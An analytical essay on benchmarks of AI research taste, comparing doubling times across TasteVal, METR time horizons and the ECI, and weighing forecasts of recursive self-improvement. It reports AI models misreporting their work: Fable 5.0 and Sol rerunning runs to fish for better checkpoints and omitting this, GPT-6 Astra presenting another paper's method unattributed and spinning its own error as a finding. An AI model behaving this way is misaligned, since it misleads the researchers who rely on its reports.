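Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, which makes a useless method look better by chance. In its notes, Fable 5.0 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A laboratory would have to check each result by hand, which removes some of the benefit of automating the work.

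Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they mainly had to implement a known idea, but they still fell short of the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of SDPO that it presented without naming the source. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. These failures suggest that Sol and Fable 5.0 lost points to poor execution as well as poor ideas. InnovationEval can't separate the two because it has no fixed Coder.

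The comparison with SDPO is also demanding, because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Other people presumably had the same aim and found nothing, but the comparison leaves them out. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU hours might also get well under 100% of SDPO's gain.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a news story from *Nature*, explains that these graders were chosen because people who have just spent months on a question can check an answer better than a tired reviewer can.

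The system used Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each project. One project was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications, but the authors gave it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other.

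According to 虎嗅网, the system settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also stopped early, with most of its time and computing unused. Some outside experts blame the software around the model and think tighter guidance would fix some of these problems. Two projects are too few to show how often such failures occur, and authors may undervalue a route they didn't take themselves, though stopping so early would be a failure on any route.

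Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they expect of employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but every piece they produced would have needed revision or been rejected.

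The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments, the same pattern as in *IdeaTaste*. In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This is a failure of interpretation, a part of research taste that TasteVal does cover, by a model with a compute multiplier of 1.60.

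Hong reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

### Whether newer models do better

None of these tests has produced a doubling time. The table shows what each one can say about progress from older to newer models.

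| Test | Models compared | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 19, released from October 2025 to July 2026 | No clear change |
| *TastyBench* | Three leading models of 2025, and some weaker ones | No clear difference between models |
| *IdeaTaste* | Six, released from April 2025 to September 2026 | Fewer matches with human ideas |
| SnyderBench, designs | 19, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2 | From mostly losing to mostly winning around January 2026 |
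| SnyderBench, questions | The same 19 | Still mostly losing |
| InnovationEval | Two that hadn't seen the answer | Too few to tell |
| Shadow evaluation | One | None measured |
| Epoch AI's own work | Six in each round | Best score up from 65% to 82% in a month |

TASTE has the most useful overlap with TasteVal. The compute multiplier on TasteVal rose about elevenfold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, but both models score within the range of chance on TASTE. The test is too small to rule out a modest improvement, since each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. But if judgment of proposals had improved as much as experimental taste, Opus 5.0 should have scored well above chance.

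The decline on *IdeaTaste* is less informative because most of the six models tested are small or inexpensive and none is on TasteVal's list. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones reached only 14%, even though the newer ones may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. However, reviewers preferred the newer models' proposals to Llama 4 Scout's.

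SnyderBench's design result is the only one that resembles TasteVal's trend, and its timing is close to TasteVal's trend break in December 2025. The two results come from different fields and different graders, which makes a shared cause more plausible. However, a win rate against a fixed opponent can change abruptly even when quality improves steadily. If a model's designs are all of similar quality, a small improvement that makes them better than Snyder's will turn most losses into wins.

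Epoch AI's top scores rose quickly, if the October and November rounds are comparable, but OpenAI's newer model did no better than its predecessor. Many of the tasks also have little to do with research taste. In InnovationEval, a paper stops being a fair test once new models have read it. To measure a trend, Owen and Bye would need a new paper for each generation of models, all equally hard to rediscover.

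### Why the same models do well and badly

Opus 4.8 has a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human experts, but scored only 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluation. Opus 5.0 scores above the experts on TasteVal but near chance on TASTE. These results can all be right, because the tests differ in ways that affect a model's score.

The missing score probably explains only part of the gap, since Opus 5.0 kept about half its multiplier when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. The system in the shadow evaluation had a harder job because it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer, and it set the standard too low.

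The chance to run experiments may matter more. A TasteVal Researcher can improve on a mediocre first guess over about two dozen experiments, whereas a model taking TASTE has to judge a project without running anything. TasteVal's closest equivalent to TASTE is predicting the next result, at which models have improved slowly. Together, the two tests suggest that models have become much better at learning from experiments than at judging ideas in advance. Choosing a research problem depends heavily on judging in advance, since nobody can try every problem first.

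SnyderBench complicates this account, because models designed those studies without running anything either. Design stands apart there because experts agree on what makes a causal design convincing, and models can learn those rules from textbooks. No textbook lists the rules for what makes a question important. Models may therefore improve quickly where a field has written down what good work looks like, whether as a score or a set of principles, and slowly where experts disagree.

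InnovationEval fits neither explanation well, since its models had a fixed goal, a numerical score and plenty of computing power. They lacked a new technique. Combining published methods is enough to match the experts on TasteVal, so a model could keep doubling its multiplier that way and still fail at finding a new method. Owen and Bye's models also had to write their own code, so some of the failure was due to engineering.

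The best evidence of skill at choosing problems would come from carrying out competing proposals and comparing the results. This would replace the experts' forecasts with outcomes, as TasteVal does for experiments. But TASTE's 50 proposals are modelled on projects for a four-month fellowship, so one person would need almost 17 years to complete them all.

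## How the trend compares with other measured trends

Measures of some other AI abilities have doubling times to compare with TasteVal's, though the other tests of research judgment do not. The best known of these measures is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

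A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about 50% of the time on average at two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

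| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

"METR's doubling time" can therefore mean more than six months, a little over four, or slightly under three, depending on the starting year. People now usually quote four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes a speed-up from one doubling every seven months to one every four.

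The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mostly because they changed the estimates for the same models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Since changing a set of around 200 tasks had this effect, a different choice of eight tasks could change TasteVal's doubling time too.

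Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. TasteVal's trend is also more certain than its levels.

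ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, they would have finished sooner and made the tasks look shorter than they are. METR's time horizons for the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

### Comparing the same months and the same models

TasteVal's interval for the recent doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, includes the time horizon's doubling time of about four months, so the data can't show that experimental taste is growing faster than the time horizon. Experimental taste has recently doubled at a rate of 4.0 times per year on TasteVal (interval 2.4 to 7.1), compared with 2.8 times per year since 2023 for the time horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (interval 2.3 to 3.4).

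But these two figures cover different periods. The newest model in METR's January fit was Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and TasteVal's fast period began the following month. Before December 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 4.3 months (interval 3.5 to 5.3), while the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). These intervals don't overlap, so the compute multiplier did double more slowly than the time horizon in that period.

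*WeirdML time horizons* covers a slightly longer period, from June 2023 to February 2026. It estimates that the time horizon on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, doubled every 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). Its author couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks, so language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need. Errors by the same factor on every task wouldn't change the doubling time, but if the models underestimated long tasks more than short ones, the true growth was faster.

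The first and last models in that fit, GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, also have results from METR and TasteVal, so the three measures can be compared over the same 32 months.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Opus 4.6 | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About 3.5 minutes | About 12 hours | About 200-fold | About 4 months |
| WeirdML time horizon | 24 minutes | 38 hours | 95-fold | 4.9 months |
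| TasteVal's compute multiplier | 0.03 | 0.40 | 13-fold | 8.5 months |

The compute multiplier has the shortest headline doubling time but the longest in this table. The comparison is rough, partly because METR tested slightly different versions of GPT-4, but the gap between 200-fold and 13-fold is large. TasteVal's rapid growth is recent, whereas the other two measures were growing quickly long before it.

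### Why the newest models are hard to measure

The natural comparison for TasteVal's recent trend is METR's time horizon over the months since December 2025, but METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR considers Time Horizon 1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

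*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a prediction that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026. She expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to calculate a useful growth rate over the ten weeks between the two models.

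The interval widens because the 50% point moves past the end of the data. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, and the testers have nothing longer. On METR's logistic curve, the time horizon in hours is then

h = 16 × 4^(1/β)

where β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the time horizon is 64 hours. If β is 0.5, it is 256 hours. Shorter tasks give some idea of β, but success on much longer tasks might fall more steeply or less steeply than they suggest.

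Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Three people working 100 hours each on a single task would cost about $36,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for salaries. TasteVal avoids this problem because stronger models can keep scoring higher within the same 40 GPU hours.

METR published a new capability update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

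Progress was harder to judge on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though ratings rose over the past year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. These findings seem to conflict unless METR's staff set a lower bar for an acceptable design than for one they would use. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

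Those ratings show improvement but not its rate, because nobody knows how many doublings separate the two descriptions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish. Choosing a research problem, the part of research taste that TasteVal omits, is one such task, so it may not get a reliable doubling time soon.

### What the expenditure horizon would add

METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent, can rise even if tasks stay the same length. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it as evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks close to frontier research.

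The expenditure horizon measures something different from the compute multiplier. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 made an improvement of about 1.3%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would need to spend $3,250 to match it, which is close to the model's expenditure horizon of $3,300.

Suppose a newer model reaches the same 1.3% in half the GPU hours and then also levels off. Its compute multiplier, measured the way TasteVal does, is twice as high, but its expenditure horizon hardly changes because people still need about $3,250 to match it. If another model levels off at 2.6%, its expenditure horizon doubles to about $6,500.

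When agents' gains level off like this, the expenditure horizon mostly tracks how good their final results are. Final scores on TasteVal have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the compute multiplier's three-month doubling time is little reason to expect the expenditure horizon to grow as fast.

The expenditure horizon also stops working once agents are better value at every budget, as Opus 5.5 already seems to be on the four TasteVal tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn plotted by cost.

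### General capability on the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tracks general ability, so it can help show whether experimental taste has grown unusually fast or has only kept up with everything else. Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks with a form of item response theory. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to d should score 50%. Only the difference between C and d affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores.

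The ECI's zero point is therefore arbitrary. A model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, so a doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless and its growth is measured in points. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Jaffe and Sherburn also fitted their trend with ECI scores in place of release dates. The growth rate again changed at GPT-5.2. Before that model, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). The two lines account for 95% of the variation, compared with 96% for the fit by date.

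At 14 points a year, 4.6 points take

4.6 ÷ 14 × 12 = 3.9 months

which is longer than the 3.0 months that Jaffe and Sherburn found by date. The difference could be due to chance, because converting the whole interval in the same way gives 2.7 to 7.5 months. It could also mean that 14 points a year is too slow for the recent period, since more than half the time it covers came before GPT-5.2. The two TasteVal fits would agree exactly if general capability had risen by about 18 points a year since then (4.6 × 12 ÷ 3.0).

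Other evidence also suggests a recent speed-up in general capability. In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's pace of progress using the AECI, the company's own capability index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was uncertain what caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's broader estimate that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. An increase from 14 to 18 points a year would be near the bottom of that range, though one company's progress need not match the industry's.

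### How much of the speed-up is specific to taste

The compute multiplier grew faster both by date and by ECI points. A speedup in general capability alone would explain only the faster growth by date, so experimental taste, as TasteVal measures it, sped up relative to general capability.

The fits give a rough idea of how much. By date, the number of doublings per month rose by a factor of 14.0 ÷ 3.0, or about 4.7. The number of doublings per ECI point rose by a factor of 15.7 ÷ 4.6, or about 3.4. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from faster growth in the ECI itself:

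4.7 ≈ 3.4 × 1.4

If general capability had sped up by 1.9 times across the industry, as the AECI did at Anthropic, the speedup specific to taste would still be about 2.5 times. All these factors are uncertain, particularly because the growth rate before GPT-5.2 is based on six models.

The 3.4 may also be partly due to the experts' scores flattening during a run. This flattening could make the compute multiplier rise faster per ECI point even if final scores kept the same relation to general capability. Fitting final scores against the ECI would help separate the two explanations.

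Training may explain some of the change too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, so they suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where the models had no external tools, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models for comparison. TasteVal's Researcher uses tools and gets an automatic score, so its conditions are closer to those in which progress sped up.

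### What laboratories measure in their own research

Benchmark scores can rise quickly without much effect on real research, so OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, covers how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as experiments and changed lines of code. The main result of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without human help, compared with 23% in March.

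Agents' success varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Monitoring a training run overlaps somewhat with interpreting results, but checking for known faults takes much less judgment than deciding what a surprising experiment means.

The overall percentage can change without any change in the agents, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of training-run checks and inference tasks. At the success rates above, the agents complete 52% of them. If the team learns from experience which tasks tend to succeed and shifts to 70% training-run checks, the same agents complete about 63%.

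Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks that they would once have done themselves, so the agents' success rate can stay level or fall even as the agents improve. TasteVal avoids this problem because every model gets the same eight tasks, but that also makes it less like laboratory work, where the tasks change.

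OpenAI's September figures had similar limits. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Among researchers running experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI also had not shown that 3.1 times more agent running time produced 3.1 times more scientific output.

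Anthropic reports results from a test that resembles part of TasteVal. It gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speed-up therefore doubled about four times in eleven months, or once every 2.7 months. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

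The rate is close to TasteVal's, but the test includes writing the code as well as choosing what to try, and it measures progress by the speed of a program. The estimate uses only the first and last models, so it can't show whether growth changed in December 2025.

Another Anthropic measure is closer to research taste. Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, then chose the better of the human's and the AI's next steps. It chose the AI's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

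The human choices in this test were unusually bad by design, so a 64% win rate doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The comparison between models is fairer because they were all tested on the same 129 moments, but the judge came from the same model family and may have been biased toward their choices.

Anthropic's other figures mostly measure quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Neither figure distinguishes choosing better experiments from running more of them.

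Time horizons estimated from benchmarks can be much longer than those measured on companies' internal tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80% success, which gives shorter time horizons than the usual 50%. The benchmark estimates, which extend METR's results with ECI scores, are 33 times as long as the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates predict.

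Some gap is to be expected. METR times people who are new to a task, and they usually need longer than a colleague who knows the project, so models that complete METR's tasks get longer time horizons. METR's tasks are also clear and self-contained, whereas much company work isn't. Estimates for the newest models exceed 16 hours, the most that METR considers reliable. A factor of 33 is a lot to explain, though, and none of these reasons obviously accounts for slower growth.

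TasteVal has no equivalent comparison with company data. The nearest evidence comes from tasks with a hidden score, where models lost about half their multiplier but the gap between an older and a newer model stayed about as large. If the same happened in a laboratory, TasteVal would exaggerate the models' level more than their rate of improvement. Naam's comparison is a reason for caution, because the rate of improvement also seems to have been lower on OpenAI's own tasks.

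### Why doubling times do not rank speeds of progress

The table puts the main trends side by side, with METR's figures converted from days to months.

| Quantity | Unit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | Computing needed, relative to the expert baseline | 14.0 months | 6.6–54 | June 2023 to December 2025 |
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | The same | 3.0 months | 1.7–5.0 | December 2025 to September 2026 |
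| TasteVal's compute multiplier, by ECI | The same | 4.6 ECI points, or about 3.9 months | 3.1–8.8 points | Since GPT-5.2 |
| TasteVal's performance multiplier | Final score, relative to the expert baseline | 14.6 months | 8.4–29.8 | June 2023 to September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon, original tasks | Human working time | 6.4 months | 5.3–7.3 | 2019 to 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, version 1.1 | Human working time | 4.3 months | 3.5–5.3 | 2023 to 2025 |
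| METR's time horizon, version 1.1 | Human working time | 2.9 months | None published | 2024 to 2025 |
| WeirdML time horizon | Human working time, as estimated by AI | 4.8 months | 3.8–5.8 | June 2023 to February 2026 |
| Anthropic's code test | Speed relative to the starting code | About 2.7 months | None (two models) | May 2025 to April 2026 |
| ECI | Points | Does not double; about 14 points a year | – | Since September 2024 |

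The shortest doubling time in the third column does not necessarily mark the fastest progress, because a doubling time depends on the quantity measured. If the side of a square field doubles every six months, its area doubles every three, but both figures describe the same growth.

The size of the change in OpenAI's success rate also depends on the measure used. Between March and the November report, the share of tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) almost tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85, while the failure rate fell by only 30%, from 77% to 54%. The success rate can't double again without passing 90%.

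Even the ECI could have a doubling time. An index defined as 2^(ECI ÷ 7) would double with every 7 points, or every six months at 14 points a year. Replacing the 7 with 3.5 would cut the doubling time to three months without any model getting better. The compute multiplier and the time horizon have more natural units than this index, but neither unit measures capability itself.

To say how large an improvement in AI capability is, we need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of "better", as one degree always means the same amount of "hotter". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists, because benchmarks measure things that are only related to capability.

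The problem can arise even within one unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models using a more flexible relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

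This may affect METR's fastest trend, a doubling every 2.9 months since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes in METR's newer tests. Less than a year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Much of that rise was in the range where extra minutes add little difficulty, so the trend could overstate how fast AI progressed in that period.

Comparing the growth of one quantity at two different times avoids some of the problems of comparing different quantities. For example, measuring a growing square field by its area instead of its side length halves the doubling time in both periods, so the ratio of the two doubling times stays the same. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubled about 4.7 times as fast after December 2025 as before.

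That ratio can still change when the conversion between two units is nonlinear, as it is between final score and compute on TasteVal. The same runs show no clear acceleration when measured by final score.

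## What the trend implies for forecasts of self-improving AI

### What Jack Clark predicted

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who quoted the three-month figure in October 2026, used it to bring forward his forecast for recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027," Clark wrote, adding that he had previously thought 2028 more likely.

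The sentence is about what will be possible, so it could come true even if no company lets a model build its successor. It also gives no probability, unlike his forecast in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he then saw a chance of roughly 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he gave 2028 alone about 30%, as much as the whole period before it. A shift of a few percentage points towards 2027 would be enough to explain the October sentence, though he may have changed his mind by much more.

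Clark treats creativity as a key unknown in how soon AI could start improving itself. In *Import AI 467*, he took an AI system's poor grades in the shadow evaluation as a sign that self-improvement could be delayed. By October he saw a tremendous advance in AI mathematics that seemed creative, and he thought TasteVal showed some signs that models were getting better at AI research too.

TasteVal is weak evidence of creativity, because none of the submissions Jaffe and Sherburn had labelled contained an invented component. It is better evidence that models are wasting less compute. The mathematical results support Clark's point more directly, but people chose most of those problems, and a proof is easier to check than a research direction.

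On 17 October, Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun, by which he means a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. He pointed to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the top score had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. He also described a new test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49, after it disputed some of the official answers and the physicists found errors in their own calculations. Clark argued that creativity in science should carry over to AI research. But both tests supply the questions and have answers that experts can check.

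Clark gives a more relevant example in a later issue of his newsletter. At the start-up Mirendil, one researcher working with AI trained a language model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. Mirendil says it has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement, and its model came close to the best openly available models but did not beat them all.

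Clark also has a stake in the matter. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is a reason to check Clark's evidence, though he has also publicised results that pointed to a later date.

### From a doubling time to a forecast

Clark did not explain step by step how a three-month doubling leads to self-improving AI. An argument that relies on the figure needs four assumptions:

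1. The compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months.
2. It grows as fast in large-scale research as it does on TasteVal.
3. The parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure improve as fast as the part it does.
4. Research is short of taste, more than of training compute, data or time.

Even if all four hold, it follows only that AI research would speed up, not that it could continue without people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It calls research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost, and an acceleration self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress with no growth in human labour or training compute.

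Clark's forecast is about automation, but Jaffe and Sherburn applied their result to two forecasting models that are mainly useful for studying acceleration. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

### The taste-only singularity

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, a simulation for predicting when AI will reach certain milestones. These include full automation of coding and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Once AI does all the coding in the simulation, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on how fast research taste improves.

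The model multiplies research taste by experiment throughput, the amount of experimenting a company can do, to get its research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency S, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute:

growth rate of S = (research taste × experiment throughput) ÷ S^β

The exponent β sets how much harder research gets as software improves. Better software has the same effect as more training compute, so it raises "effective compute" and produces more capable models with better taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

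If the number of chips and the experiment throughput stay fixed, each doubling of S raises taste by a factor of 2^m and the difficulty by a factor of 2^β, so the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^(m − β). When β is 1, each doubling makes growth about 1.4 times as fast if m is 1.5, but only about 0.7 times as fast if m is 0.5. The forecasters call the case where m is greater than β a taste-only singularity, because better taste alone makes each doubling come sooner than the last. The simulation caps taste, so growth doesn't become infinite.

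Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, then replaced his rate of taste improvement with theirs. Both rates are in ECI points.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
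| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

This brings the median forward by about 19 months, from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the recent rate continues, that it holds in frontier research, and that the rest of research taste improves equally fast, and they keep Kokotajlo's other parameters.

The 95% interval for the 4.6 points is 3.1 to 8.8, so TasteVal is a reason to lean towards faster improvement but doesn't rule out the 8 that Kokotajlo already used. A run at the slow end of the interval would probably have moved the median slightly later.

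TasteVal's measured rate comes from eight tasks, but it is still useful here because it is a considerable improvement on the very uncertain scale used in the AI Futures Model. That model places AI on a scale of human ability, where a researcher three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Someone nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7³, or about 50 times, but no such person exists. Even within the human range, a survey with 12 responses is among the few checks on the scale.

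### Whether the doubling continues

If the fitted trend continues to the end of 2027, Clark's date, the compute multiplier would reach about 60. Starting from the same level in September 2026, it would reach about 15 with a doubling time of 5.0 months and about 1,000 with a doubling time of 1.7 months.

If an expert needed all 40 GPU hours to reach a result, a model with a multiplier of 60 would match it in 40 minutes. Scoring a solution can take several minutes, so the model would need to find an expert-level answer within its first few experiments. With a multiplier of 1,000, it would have less than two and a half minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn could keep measuring growth beyond this point by using stronger references, but the comparisons would then be at scores no expert had reached, so a multiplier of 60 wouldn't mean the same thing as a multiplier of 2 does now.

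Known methods could also run out before then. Cunningham and colleagues count fast-diminishing returns to AI's optimisation work among the best evidence against an acceleration. Some improvements have a hard limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better taste can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

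Research could change even if the trend stops before the end of 2027. At the recent rate, two more doublings from Opus 5.5 would take six months and give a multiplier of about 9. But a forecast of superintelligence in 2028 requires much more than two doublings.

### Whether large-scale research follows the same rate

Jaffe and Sherburn assume only that the growth rate on TasteVal carries over to frontier research, not the multiplier. Models could be much worse at frontier research than on TasteVal and still improve at the same rate. The tasks with a hidden score give this some support, since the older and newer model lost similar shares of their multipliers.

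No laboratory separates Researcher and Coder as TasteVal does, so another experiment removed the separation. Opus 4.8 attempted all eight tasks as a single agent that wrote and ran its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so the separation doesn't seem to create or hide much ability. The single agent started about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score. The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether the growth rate would be the same without the separation.

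Neither experiment deals with scale. Laboratories test ideas on small models because large training runs are expensive, but an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the basic training on text, has been about 1.5 times a year at small scale but 2.5 times at frontier scale. If the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in large models, skill at quick experiments on one chip could matter less than TasteVal suggests.

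Models also had a discouraging result on InnovationEval, where they fell far short of a recent human method, but this provides little evidence about how fast they are improving. The assumption that the doubling rate transfers beyond TasteVal is plausible but almost untested.

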